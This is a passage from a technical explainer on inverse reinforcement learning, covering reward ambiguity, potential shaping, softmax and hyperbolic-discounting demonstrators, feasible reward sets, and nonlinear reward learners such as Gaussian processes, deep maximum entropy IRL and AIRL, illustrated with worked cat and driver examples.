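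The condition simplifies to $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_aV$, because the value of following the policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives it this way. In every state, $a_1$ must lead to next states worth at least as much on average as those that $a$ leads to. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does next.

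Take a cat that can go to the rug or the windowsill at every step, and always goes to the windowsill. With the rug listed first and $\gamma=0.9$,

$$P_{\text{sill}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{rug}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad (I-0.9P_{\text{sill}})^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&9\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Both entries of the list multiply out to $R_{\text{sill}}-R_{\text{rug}}$. The cat's behaviour is optimal whenever the windowsill is worth at least as much as the rug. Rewards of 0 for the rug and 1 for the windowsill meet this condition, as do 0 and 1,000, or −6 and −5.

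A reward $R$ that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. No action changes the agent's total reward, so every policy is optimal in any environment. The same holds for any reward that is equal in all states.

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the passing rewards geometrically. Each inequality cuts the space of reward lists in half along a plane through the origin, and the passing rewards are those on the correct side of every plane. Constant rewards always pass, so the case the paper lists in which only the zero reward passes cannot strictly arise. Sometimes, though, only constant rewards pass. For example, if the cat tosses a coin at every step when it could have gone straight to either place, its behaviour is optimal only if the two places are worth the same. Usually, infinitely many rewards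 pass even after the observer discards the constant ones.

### Picking one reward by its margin

Ng and Russell wanted a single answer, so they added a preference for some of the passing rewards over others. They chose the $R$ that solves

$$\max_R\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\neq a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\big]_i-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|R_i|$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R_i|\leq R_{\max}$. The first sum adds up the margin in each state, which is how far the demonstrator's action beats the next best one. The second sum is a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The limit $R_{\max}$ is necessary because otherwise the program could double every reward to double the margin. The objective and the constraints are linear, apart from the minimum and the absolute values, which standard tricks remove, so ordinary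 linear programming solves the problem quickly.

For the cat, with $R_{\max}=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the program assigns a reward of −1 to the rug and 1 to the windowsill. These values imply that the cat dislikes the rug as much as it likes the windowsill, but nothing in its behaviour suggests this. If the observer only allows rewards between 0 and 1, the rug gets 0. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the program returns the zero reward, which the margin was supposed to exclude.

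Other tie-breaking rules give other answers. Komanduru and Honorio require a margin of at least 1 and then minimise the total size of the rewards. For the cat, this doesn't produce a unique answer, since giving the rug 0 and the windowsill 1 ties with giving them −1 and 0. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the centre of the set of passing rewards. If that means a plain average over all passing rewards between −1 and 1, the rug gets −1/3 and the windowsill 1/3.

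Behaviour is evidence for one reward over another only if it is more probable under that reward. All these rewards make the same actions optimal, so the cat's trips to the windowsill are not evidence for any one of them over the others. Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics", and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices made to get a unique solution. One can defend them as a prior belief that real rewards are mostly zero, as in the Bayesian reading of the last section, but that belief comes from the observer, not from the cat's behaviour. A large margin is easier to justify when the aim is to train another agent, because a learner that gets almost the same reward for a mistake as for the right action may not learn the difference.

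*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses extra data to rule out the zero reward. It takes trajectories from a poor policy, such as one that acts at random, and picks the reward that most favours the expert over that policy. A few poor trajectories were enough in the paper's experiments. The size of the difference is still a convention, but the claim that the expert does better than chance is at least information about the expert.

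### Two changes that leave every choice the same

The cat's reward depends only on where it is. Rewards that also depend on the action and the next state can be more ambiguous, and two kinds of change to the reward function account for much of this ambiguity.

One is potential shaping. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

$$r_2(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+r_1(s,a,s')$$

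At each step, the agent gains the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose it moves from A to B and then from B to the end, with a reward of 0 for the first step, a reward of 1 for the second, and $\gamma=0.9$. Let the potential be 10 at B and 0 at A and at the end.

| Step | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
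| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to end | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Discounted return from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 |

Someone who takes the original rewards at face value would conclude that the agent doesn't care about B and wants to reach the end, but from the reshaped rewards they would conclude that it loves arriving at B and hates to leave. The agent leaves B at once under both sets of rewards, even if it can stay, though someone looking at the reshaped rewards might predict otherwise. Suppose waiting at B gives a reward of 0 under the original rewards. Leaving at once is then worth 1, and waiting one step before leaving is worth 0.9. Under the reshaped rewards, waiting gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, leaving at once is worth −9, and waiting one step before leaving is worth −9.1. Leaving at once is better by 0.1 in both cases.

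In general, potential shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it doesn't change how those actions compare. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is potential shaping in an environment that never ends, with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, but not if the trip can end. In the A to B example, adding 1 to the reward for every step would make leaving B worth 2 and waiting there forever worth 10, so the agent would stay.

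The other change is redistribution over next states. It alters what the agent gets for different outcomes of the same action, while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[r_1(s,a,s')]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[r_2(s,a,s')]$$

The driver at the junction incurs a penalty of 1 for taking the motorway, plus any penalty for getting out of a jam. If the motorway penalty is instead 0 when the road is clear and 5 when the driver runs into a jam, which happens 20% of the time, the average is still 1. The first reward function seems to describe a driver who dislikes motorways and the second a driver who dislikes only jams, but both lead to the same choices as long as the risk of a jam stays at 20%. Redistributing reward in this way can also assign any reward to an outcome that never happens.

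### How much each choice rule fixes

Skalse and Abate proved that if the demonstrator follows softmax choice or maximum causal entropy, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. They treat $\beta$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities as known.

For maximum causal entropy the reason is short. With $\beta=1$, rearranging the last formula of the previous section gives

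$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$$

An observer who knows the policy can choose any value $V(s)$ for each state, and the formula returns a reward that produces exactly that policy and those values. Any two choices of values give rewards that differ by potential shaping. Setting all the values to zero makes the reward equal to the policy's log probabilities, so the reward that penalised a jam by 0.69 was the true reward with potential shaping applied.

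Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The junction and the jam have two actions each, so there are four rewards to find. The policy gives only two independent numbers, the probability of taking the motorway and the probability of taking the slip road, which is one too few for each state. Larger problems also have one too few per state, however many actions there are.

This ambiguity does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. Potential shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, the potential of the starting state, and redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected total. So any reward that fits the softmax driver ranks all policies correctly, including ones the driver never uses. Skalse and Abate also proved the converse, that two rewards rank all policies alike only if some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication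 by a positive number turns one into the other. An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can't tell the scale of the reward either, but the ranking doesn't depend on scale. The ranking is no longer guaranteed to be correct if the transitions or the discount factor change, which a later section covers.

Optimal behaviour fixes much less. Skalse and Abate showed that $r_2$ has the same optimal policies as $r_1$ exactly when there is some number $\psi(s)$ for each state such that

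$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[r_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')]\leq\psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $r_1$ and for no others. In other words, the observer can make up a value for each state as before, then give the optimal actions whatever reward achieves that value, and give every other action any lower reward. The driver who always takes the motorway, at an expected cost of 1.9, may think that the back road costs 2 or 2,000.

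The observer can therefore hardly ever recover the ranking of policies. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and always takes the best. It would behave the same if the rewards were 2, 0 and 1, which reverse the order of the last two actions. According to Skalse and Abate, such pairs of rewards exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. The observer can still recover the full ranking in particular cases. For example, if the agent freely uses two of the three actions, both must be best and the remaining one worst.

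An observer can recover even the set of optimal policies only if the demonstrator shows every optimal action. For example, waiting in a traffic jam and taking the slip road may both reduce a driver's reward by 5, but the driver may always take the slip road out of habit. The observer then can't tell whether waiting is just as good or much worse. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer can't recover all the optimal policies from a demonstrator who breaks ties this way.

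### Why mistakes carry information

An agent that sometimes chooses worse actions can reveal more about its reward than one that always chooses the best. A cat that always acts optimally and goes to the windowsill reveals only that the windowsill is worth at least as much as the rug. Suppose instead that the cat follows softmax choice with $\beta=1$ and goes to the windowsill 71% of the time. Then $\gamma$ times the difference in reward equals $\log(0.71/0.29)\approx 0.9$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the windowsill is worth about 1 more than the rug. The reward is now determined up to an additive constant, partly because it depends only on the state.

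An agent that follows a softmax choice rule makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose, so an observer can infer the size of the loss from how often the agent makes that mistake. A perfect agent never makes mistakes, so the observer can't infer these losses from its actions.

But the theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. With a finite record, an agent can be too good to be informative. Suppose it chooses between two options that differ by 1, and the observer knows $\beta$ and sees 100 choices:

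| Beta | How often it takes the better option | Standard error of the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 99.995% | no usable estimate |

The best demonstrator for this purpose has a $\beta$ of about 2.4 and errs about once in twelve choices. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the choices are so random that sampling noise obscures the preference. When $\beta$ is 10, the agent errs about once in 22,000 choices, so a hundred choices almost certainly contain no mistake, and the observer learns little more than which option is better.

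How much the observer learns about the rewards also depends on the form of the noise. Suppose an agent takes the best of three actions nine times in ten and otherwise picks among all three at random. It chooses them with probabilities of 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, whether the worst action's reward is 1 or 1,000 below the best. Its mistakes therefore give the observer no information about the rewards. The observer learns from noise by assuming that mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare, and a later section covers what happens when the assumed rule is wrong.

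### Agents that discount in other ways

All these results assume exponential discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Experiments suggest that people and other animals are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$ and falls fast at first and slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) works out what behaviour reveals about such agents.

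The first difficulty is to say what optimal behaviour would be. In their example, buying a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, the benefit afterwards is worth 30 and going home is worth 0. With $k=1$, someone deciding whether to join values the full plan at

$$-1-\tfrac{16}{2}+\tfrac{30}{3}=1$$

and so prefers it to going home. Once at the gym, the same person values exercising at $-16+30/2=-1$ and would rather go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every case.

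Skalse and Abate define three ways to deal with the conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins the gym and exercises. A naive agent plans afresh at each step without expecting to change its mind, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would change its mind, so it never joins. The same reward function therefore produces three different behaviours, and an observer who sees someone decline to join cannot tell whether that person dislikes gyms or expects to go home without exercising.

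They then add softmax noise to each type. For naive and sophisticated agents, the policy determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which again shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. For all three types, they prove that the policy leaves too much about the reward undetermined to work out what an agent with a different discount function would do. In particular, it doesn't determine the best policy for an exponential discounter, unless the two agents give the same weight to a reward one step away. The result covers nearly every environment in which all episodes end after a bounded number of steps.

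Suppose, for example, that a person gives tomorrow half the weight of today and accepts an offer with a probability that implies they value it at 0.5. The offer could be an effort with a reward of −1 today and 3 tomorrow (−1 + 3/2 = 0.5), or a treat with a reward of 1.5 today and a hangover with a reward of −2 tomorrow (1.5 − 2/2 = 0.5). Someone who gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9 would value the effort at 1.7 and the treat at −0.3. An adviser who wants to help the person act more patiently can't tell from this probability whether to encourage or discourage accepting the offer.

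In this form, the problem also arises with exponential discounting, for example if the person's discount factor is 0.5 and the adviser's is 0.9. But the adviser could then adopt the person's discount factor and get a consistent plan. A hyperbolic discounter has no consistent plan to adopt, so anyone who wants to know what is best for that person has to bring in another standard, and the recovered reward may be wrong when used with that standard. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone can't adequately describe the preferences of such agents.

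### Estimating the set of rewards that fit

A real observer has a limited record instead of the policy. Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 that, since behaviour does not single out one reward, the observer should estimate all the rewards that fit. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define this feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator with policy $\pi_E$ as

$$\mathcal{R}=\{\,r : J^{\pi_E}(r)=J^{*}(r)\,\}$$

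where $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from the start and $J^*(r)$ is the most that any policy can expect. The set doesn't shrink to a single reward as data accumulate. What shrinks is the error about where its boundary lies.

Some of that error comes from not knowing what the demonstrator does. If an optimal demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to the state reveals everything there is to learn about its policy there, so the observer only has to see every state that the demonstrator ever visits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* bounds the chance that $N$ independent trajectories miss at least one of those states by

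$$n_E(1-p)^N$$

where $n_E$ is the number of such states and $p$ is the chance that a trajectory passes through the rarest of them. With 100 states and a $p$ of 1%, about 760 trajectories bring the risk of missing anything below 5%. After that, more demonstrations add nothing about the policy. With a softmax demonstrator the observer has to estimate probabilities, and the error keeps falling with the square root of the number of visits. Perfect behaviour has less to reveal, but reveals it sooner.

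The rest of the error comes from the transition probabilities, if the observer doesn't know them. Komanduru and Honorio proved an early guarantee for this case, which they believed to be the first for any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. To be sure with probability $1-\delta$ that the observed policy really is optimal for the recovered reward, it suffices to have

$$m\;\geq\;\frac{64\,\big(1+\gamma(n-1)\big)^2}{\alpha\,\kappa^2\,(1-\gamma)^4}\,\ln\!\big(4kn/\delta\big)$$

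samples. Here $n$ is the number of states, $k$ the number of actions and $\alpha$ a lower limit on the chance of reaching each state from the start in one step. The margin $\kappa$ is the smallest advantage of the demonstrator's action over any other, under a reward whose absolute values add up to 1. For the cat, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\kappa=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound asks for about 27 million samples, in a problem that a few dozen would settle. The way it grows is more useful than its size. It rises roughly with the square of the number of states, and halving the margin quadruples it. If the margin is zero, so that some other action is exactly as good, no finite number of samples is enough, because the slightest error in the transitions can make the observed policy look suboptimal.

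According to Lazzati and colleagues, the 2023 algorithm of Metelli and colleagues estimates the whole feasible set accurately, with high probability, from a number of samples that grows at most quadratically with the number of states. The algorithm assumes that the observer can choose any state and sample either the demonstrator's action there or what follows an action.

Quadratic growth is manageable for a thousand states but not for a helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. Lazzati and colleagues proved that no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large, even if the rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features. A reward is either in the set or out of it, and it is excluded if the demonstrator's action is even slightly suboptimal under it in a single state that matters. The observer must therefore know what the demonstrator does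 nearly everywhere.

They propose to grade rewards instead. A reward is more compatible with the demonstrations the smaller the shortfall $J^*(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r)$, which is how much the demonstrator would lose if that were the reward it cared about. A reward that makes the back road better than the motorway by 0.01 is not in the feasible set of a driver who always takes the motorway, but its shortfall is only 0.01. An estimate of the shortfall needs only averages over the demonstrator's trips. To estimate the transitions well enough for this, with error at most $\epsilon$, their algorithm needs a number of samples that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

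$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

in an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and trips of $H$ steps. Half the error takes four times the data. With linear structure, the number of features replaces the number of states, so the size of the state space no longer matters. If the observer has only a fixed log and cannot explore, the requirement also grows in inverse proportion to how often the rarest relevant situation appears in it.

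Using the shortfall solves the statistical problem but does not resolve the original ambiguity. The zero reward has a shortfall of zero, so it is as compatible with the observed behaviour as the true reward is.

### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

People seldom act optimally, so a feasible set that assumes they do may exclude the true reward. As one remedy, Lazzati and colleagues define a wider set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator falls short of optimal performance by an amount between two given limits.

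Adding a suboptimal demonstrator can narrow the range of possible rewards. At the junction, an expert who always takes the motorway shows only that the back road is no better. Suppose the observer also sees a novice who always takes the back road, and knows that the novice loses at most 1.5 per trip by doing so. The back road must then be worse by between 0 and 1.5, and the true figure is 1.1. Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that data from suboptimal demonstrators shrink the feasible set in this way, but they still needed one optimal demonstrator.

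Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that requirement. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far it falls short of the best policy. The observer keeps the rewards that respect every limit:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D})=\bigcap_{k}\{\,r:\ \max_{d}\, r\cdot d-r\cdot d_k\leq\epsilon_k\,\}$$

Here $d_k$ lists the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each state-action pair, and the maximum is over all the lists that a policy can produce. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale and excludes the zero reward.

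Suppose a demonstrator chooses the best of three options 90% of the time and another option 10% of the time, and the observer knows that it loses at most 0.02 reward per choice on average. If a different option were better than its usual choice, the demonstrator would lose at least 90% of the difference on average. So no option can be better than the usual choice by more than 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022. The observer can therefore tell that the usual choice is at least close to the best, even though the demonstrator doesn't always choose it.

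Kim and colleagues prove two general guarantees of this kind, both meant to ensure that the truly optimal policy loses little under every reward left in the set. In one theorem, its loss is at most the distance between its list and some mixture of the demonstrators' lists, plus the average of their declared limits, weighted as in that mixture. For the three options, this bound is 0.22, ten times the bound from the direct argument. The other theorem can apply even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. It requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator is near its limit under a correct reward and would exceed that limit under the wrong one.

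Narrowing the set of possible rewards takes demonstrators who cover a broad range of states and actions. In a problem with one state, if no demonstrator ever takes the best option, a reward that is zero for that option and equal for all the others always fits the behaviour. A demonstrator who tries something new can exclude rewards of this type. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used ten state-action pairs between them. A reward of 0.1 on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere fits them all perfectly. If a new demonstrator spends 30% of its time on other pairs, it falls at least 0.03 short of the optimum under that reward. If its declared limit on that shortfall is below 0.03, the reward is ruled out. Kim and colleagues guarantee that the set of possible rewards shrinks when the limit is below the share of time on new pairs divided by the number of old pairs, which is 0.03 in this example.

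They also construct cases in which the error of the two main alternatives stays above a fixed level even as the bound for the feasible set falls towards zero. One alternative fits a maximum entropy model with a separate $\beta$ for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. A maximum likelihood fit tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared bad habits. In experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models, the feasible-set method did better than the baselines.

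The method's weak point is the declared limits on demonstrators' losses. An observer who knows that a novice loses at most 1.5 per trip already knows something about the reward, and it isn't obvious where that knowledge would come from if the reward is hidden. A limit that is too generous excludes few rewards, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward, which the theorems assume doesn't happen. The method replaces an assumption about how mistakes arise with one about how much reward they lose. Even tight limits never exclude a constant reward, under which no demonstrator loses anything, so Kim and colleagues still need another rule to choose a useful reward from those that remain.

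## Learned assessors for non-linear rewards

The methods described so far mostly represent a reward as a table, with a separate number for each state or action, or as a weighted sum of features. A table gives no estimate for states the demonstrator never visited, while a weighted sum does but assumes each feature's contribution to the reward doesn't depend on the other features.

Some rewards break that assumption. Suppose a cat likes a spot only if it is both sunny and quiet. Such a spot is worth 1 and any other spot is worth 0. If sun alone adds nothing and quiet alone adds nothing, a weighted sum gives the two together nothing as well. An observer can still fit one. Let the cat follow softmax choice with $\beta=1$ among four spots, one of each kind:

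| Spot | True reward | How often the cat picks it | Reward in the best linear fit | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny and quiet | 1 | 47.5% | 1.24 | 42.3% |
| Sunny and noisy | 0 | 17.5% | 0.62 | 22.7% |
| Shady and quiet | 0 | 17.5% | 0.62 | 22.7% |
| Shady and noisy | 0 | 17.5% | 0 | 12.2% |

The cat and the fitted model both choose a sunny spot 65% of the time and a quiet one 65% of the time, so their feature averages match exactly. But every prediction is off by about 5 percentage points, and more data would not help. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that equal feature averages earn equal reward also fails, because it requires a linear reward. An agent that copied the fitted policy would choose the good spot 42% of the time instead of 48%.

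The model does worse when the cat prefers a middle value. Suppose the cat assigns a value of 1 to a spot at 20 °C and 0 to spots at 10 °C and 30 °C. It picks the 20 °C spot 58% of the time and each of the others 21%, so its choices average 20 °C, the same as random choices would. The weight on temperature therefore stays at zero, and the model predicts no preference.

The observer could repair both fits by adding features, such as the product of "sunny" and "quiet" or the square of the temperature. But the observer would have to know in advance which ones matter, and 20 yes-or-no features have 190 pairs and over a million combinations. The alternative is an assessor, a trained model that takes a state, an action or a whole trajectory and returns an estimated reward. It learns from the demonstrations how the features combine.

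### Gaussian processes

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used an assessor that assumes only that states with similar features have similar rewards. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points jointly follow a normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of two states with feature lists $x_i$ and $x_j$:

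$$k(x_i,x_j)=v\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_{k}\lambda_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2\Big)$$

Here $v$ is the overall variance of the reward and $\lambda_k$ is the relevance of feature $k$. If $\lambda_k$ is zero, feature $k$ does not affect the reward. The algorithm learns these numbers along with the reward, so it also selects features.

Take a single feature, with $v=\lambda=1$, and suppose the observer knows that the reward at one point is 2. The kernel then implies the following estimates elsewhere:

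| Distance from the known point | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The estimate stays near 2 close by and returns to the prior mean of 0 far away, where the standard deviation also returns to its prior value of 1.

In inverse reinforcement learning the observer knows no rewards at all. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the rewards $u$ at a set of chosen points as unknowns, and look for the values of $u$, $v$ and $\lambda$ that maximise

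$$\log P(D\mid r=K_{r,u}K_{u,u}^{-1}u)+\log P(u,v,\lambda)$$

$K_{u,u}$ contains the kernel values between the chosen points, and $K_{r,u}$ contains the values between all states and the chosen points. The first term is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations $D$ under the soft action values from earlier. The second term favours simple kernels and similar rewards for similar states.

A reward that is zero everywhere is a problem here too, in a new form. It would score best, because the second term grows without limit as the $u$ and the $\lambda_k$ all shrink towards zero. Ordinary regression avoids this because the data fix the outputs. To prevent it here, Levine and colleagues had to add noise to the positions of the chosen points, and a prior that penalises kernels under which one point's reward determines another's.

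Their algorithm also uses only the estimated reward and discards the standard deviation. They suggested using it later to plan cautiously, or to ask the expert for demonstrations where the reward is most uncertain. The standard deviation would still be too small, because the formula treats the rewards at the chosen points as exact, although the algorithm inferred them from behaviour. Lee, Choi and Oh pointed out in 2016 that most methods lack information especially about low-reward regions, because a good demonstrator avoids them. They added demonstrations of what not to do, and also used a Gaussian process as the assessor.

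### Objectworld and the police car

Levine and colleagues tested the method on Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects at random positions. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its actions send it in a random direction. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which reuses the benchmark, sets the reward at 1 for cells within three steps of a red object and two steps of a blue one, −1 for cells near a red object only, and 0 elsewhere. Being near a blue object therefore raises the reward only when a red object is also near.

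The score was the reward lost by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. With 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true reward. Those 16 paths contain 128 steps, in a world of 1,024 cells. The linear maximum entropy method improved with more examples but still performed worse, even with up to 128 paths and a prior that favoured few features. The Gaussian process also kept its advantage as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, with only two of them relevant.

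In one version, the yes-or-no features indicated whether an object was within one step, within two, and so on up to 32. A weighted sum of these can give any reward to any single distance, which solves the middle-value problem, but it still can't make blue count only near red.

A second test used a simulated motorway where the driver should go fast, but no more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than the older methods on the road it learned from, but much better on new roads. The older methods had found a reward that worked on the first road without capturing what the driver was rewarded for.

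Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and would expect little difference where good features are already known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) later stacked Gaussian processes in layers, and still treated Levine and colleagues' method as the state of the art on Objectworld. The main drawback of that method is computation time. Each fitting step inverts $K_{u,u}$, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of chosen points, and a reward that varies a lot needs many points.

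### Passing the count difference into a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, whose cost per estimate doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The maximum entropy gradient, observed counts minus predicted counts, needs only a small change. For a network with weights $\theta$ that gives state $s$ the reward $r_\theta(s)$,

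$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{s}\big(\mu_D(s)-\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits $s$ and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often the model predicts it will. The first factor says whether the reward of each state should go up or down. The second, which backpropagation computes, says how each weight affects that reward. If the network is a plain weighted sum, the second factor is the list of features and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

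The cat example shows what the hidden layers add. At the best linear fit, observed minus predicted frequencies are +0.053 for the sunny, quiet spot, −0.053 for each spot with one good feature, and +0.053 for the shady, noisy spot. These errors cancel over the two sunny spots and over the two quiet spots, so both weights have a gradient of zero and learning stops with all four predictions wrong. If we add a hidden unit that outputs $\max(0,\ \text{sunny}+\text{quiet}-1)$, which is 1 for the sunny, quiet spot and 0 for the rest, its weight has a gradient of +0.053, so learning continues until the predictions are right.

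Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It did about as well as the best existing methods on standard benchmarks, and better on a new one whose reward varied sharply. With wider filters, the network could also learn spatial features from a raw map, so no one had to compute distances to objects beforehand.

The method still solves the forward problem after every change to the weights, which restricts it to environments small enough to plan through completely.

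### Sampling the normalising constant

For a robot arm with continuous joint angles, nobody can list the paths or sweep over the states. The likelihood of a demonstrated trajectory $\tau$ is $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$, where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is its total reward, and the normalising constant $Z$ adds up $\exp(R_\theta)$ over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates $Z$ by importance sampling. It draws $M$ trajectories from some policy $q$ and divides each term by its chance of being drawn:

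$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Suppose there are ten paths, one with reward 3 and nine with reward 0. The true $Z$ is $e^3+9\approx29.1$. If $q$ picks paths uniformly, each sample contributes 200.9 for the good path or 10 for any other. The average over many samples is right, but 59% of the time, five samples all miss the good path and give an estimate of 10. If $q$ picks the good path 69% of the time and each other path 3.4% of the time, every sample gives 29.1.

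That ideal sampler is the softmax policy for the current reward. Guided cost learning therefore trains a policy alongside the assessor, alternating small updates to each. The policy learns to produce trajectories that the assessor scores highly, and the assessor learns to give lower scores to those that the demonstrator doesn't produce. But if the policy never reaches some part of the environment, training won't correct a mistakenly high reward there.

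### A classifier with a reward inside it

Finn and colleagues also showed that this procedure is a form of generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator, a trained classifier, tries to distinguish them from real ones. Here the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real samples. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that classifying whole trajectories gives training signals with high variance. Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017), or AIRL, therefore classifies single transitions. Its estimate of the chance that a transition came from the demonstrator is

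$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{1+\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-f(s,a,s')}},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, and $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping. Ideally, $h$ absorbs the shaping and leaves $g$ as a reward that remains useful when the environment changes.

Training alternates between two steps:

1. Run the current policy, then adjust $g$ and $h$ so that $D$ is high on the demonstrator's transitions and low on the policy's.
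2. Improve the policy, using $\log D-\log(1-D)$ as its reward. This equals $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, so the policy maximises $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier can do no better than assign every transition a probability of one half. This requires $\exp f=\pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ is the log probability of the demonstrator's action. Kang stresses that this is no new information, since counting actions gives the same thing. Using this quantity also gave a jam a penalty of 0.69 instead of 5. Anything AIRL adds must come from splitting $f$ into $g$ and $h$.

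Kang proves that $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- the true reward depends only on the state, and so do $g$ and $h$;
- each action has a single possible outcome;
- every state can follow some other state or itself, and a chain of shared predecessors links all the states (two states share a predecessor if the agent can reach both from the same place in one step);
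- training reaches the exact solution.

The cat that moves between the rug and the windowsill meets these conditions. It values the rug at 0 and the windowsill at 1 and, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, goes to the windowsill 71% of the time, wherever it starts. The log probabilities are −0.34 for the windowsill and −1.24 for the rug. For $f$ to equal these log probabilities, $0.9\,h$ must be 0.9 higher at the windowsill than at the rug, so $h$ must be 1 higher. Because the probabilities don't depend on where the cat starts, $g(s)-h(s)$ must be the same in both places, so $g$ must also be 1 higher at the windowsill. With $h$ set to zero on the rug, $g$ is −1.24 for the rug and −0.24 for the windowsill, which are the true rewards minus 1.24.

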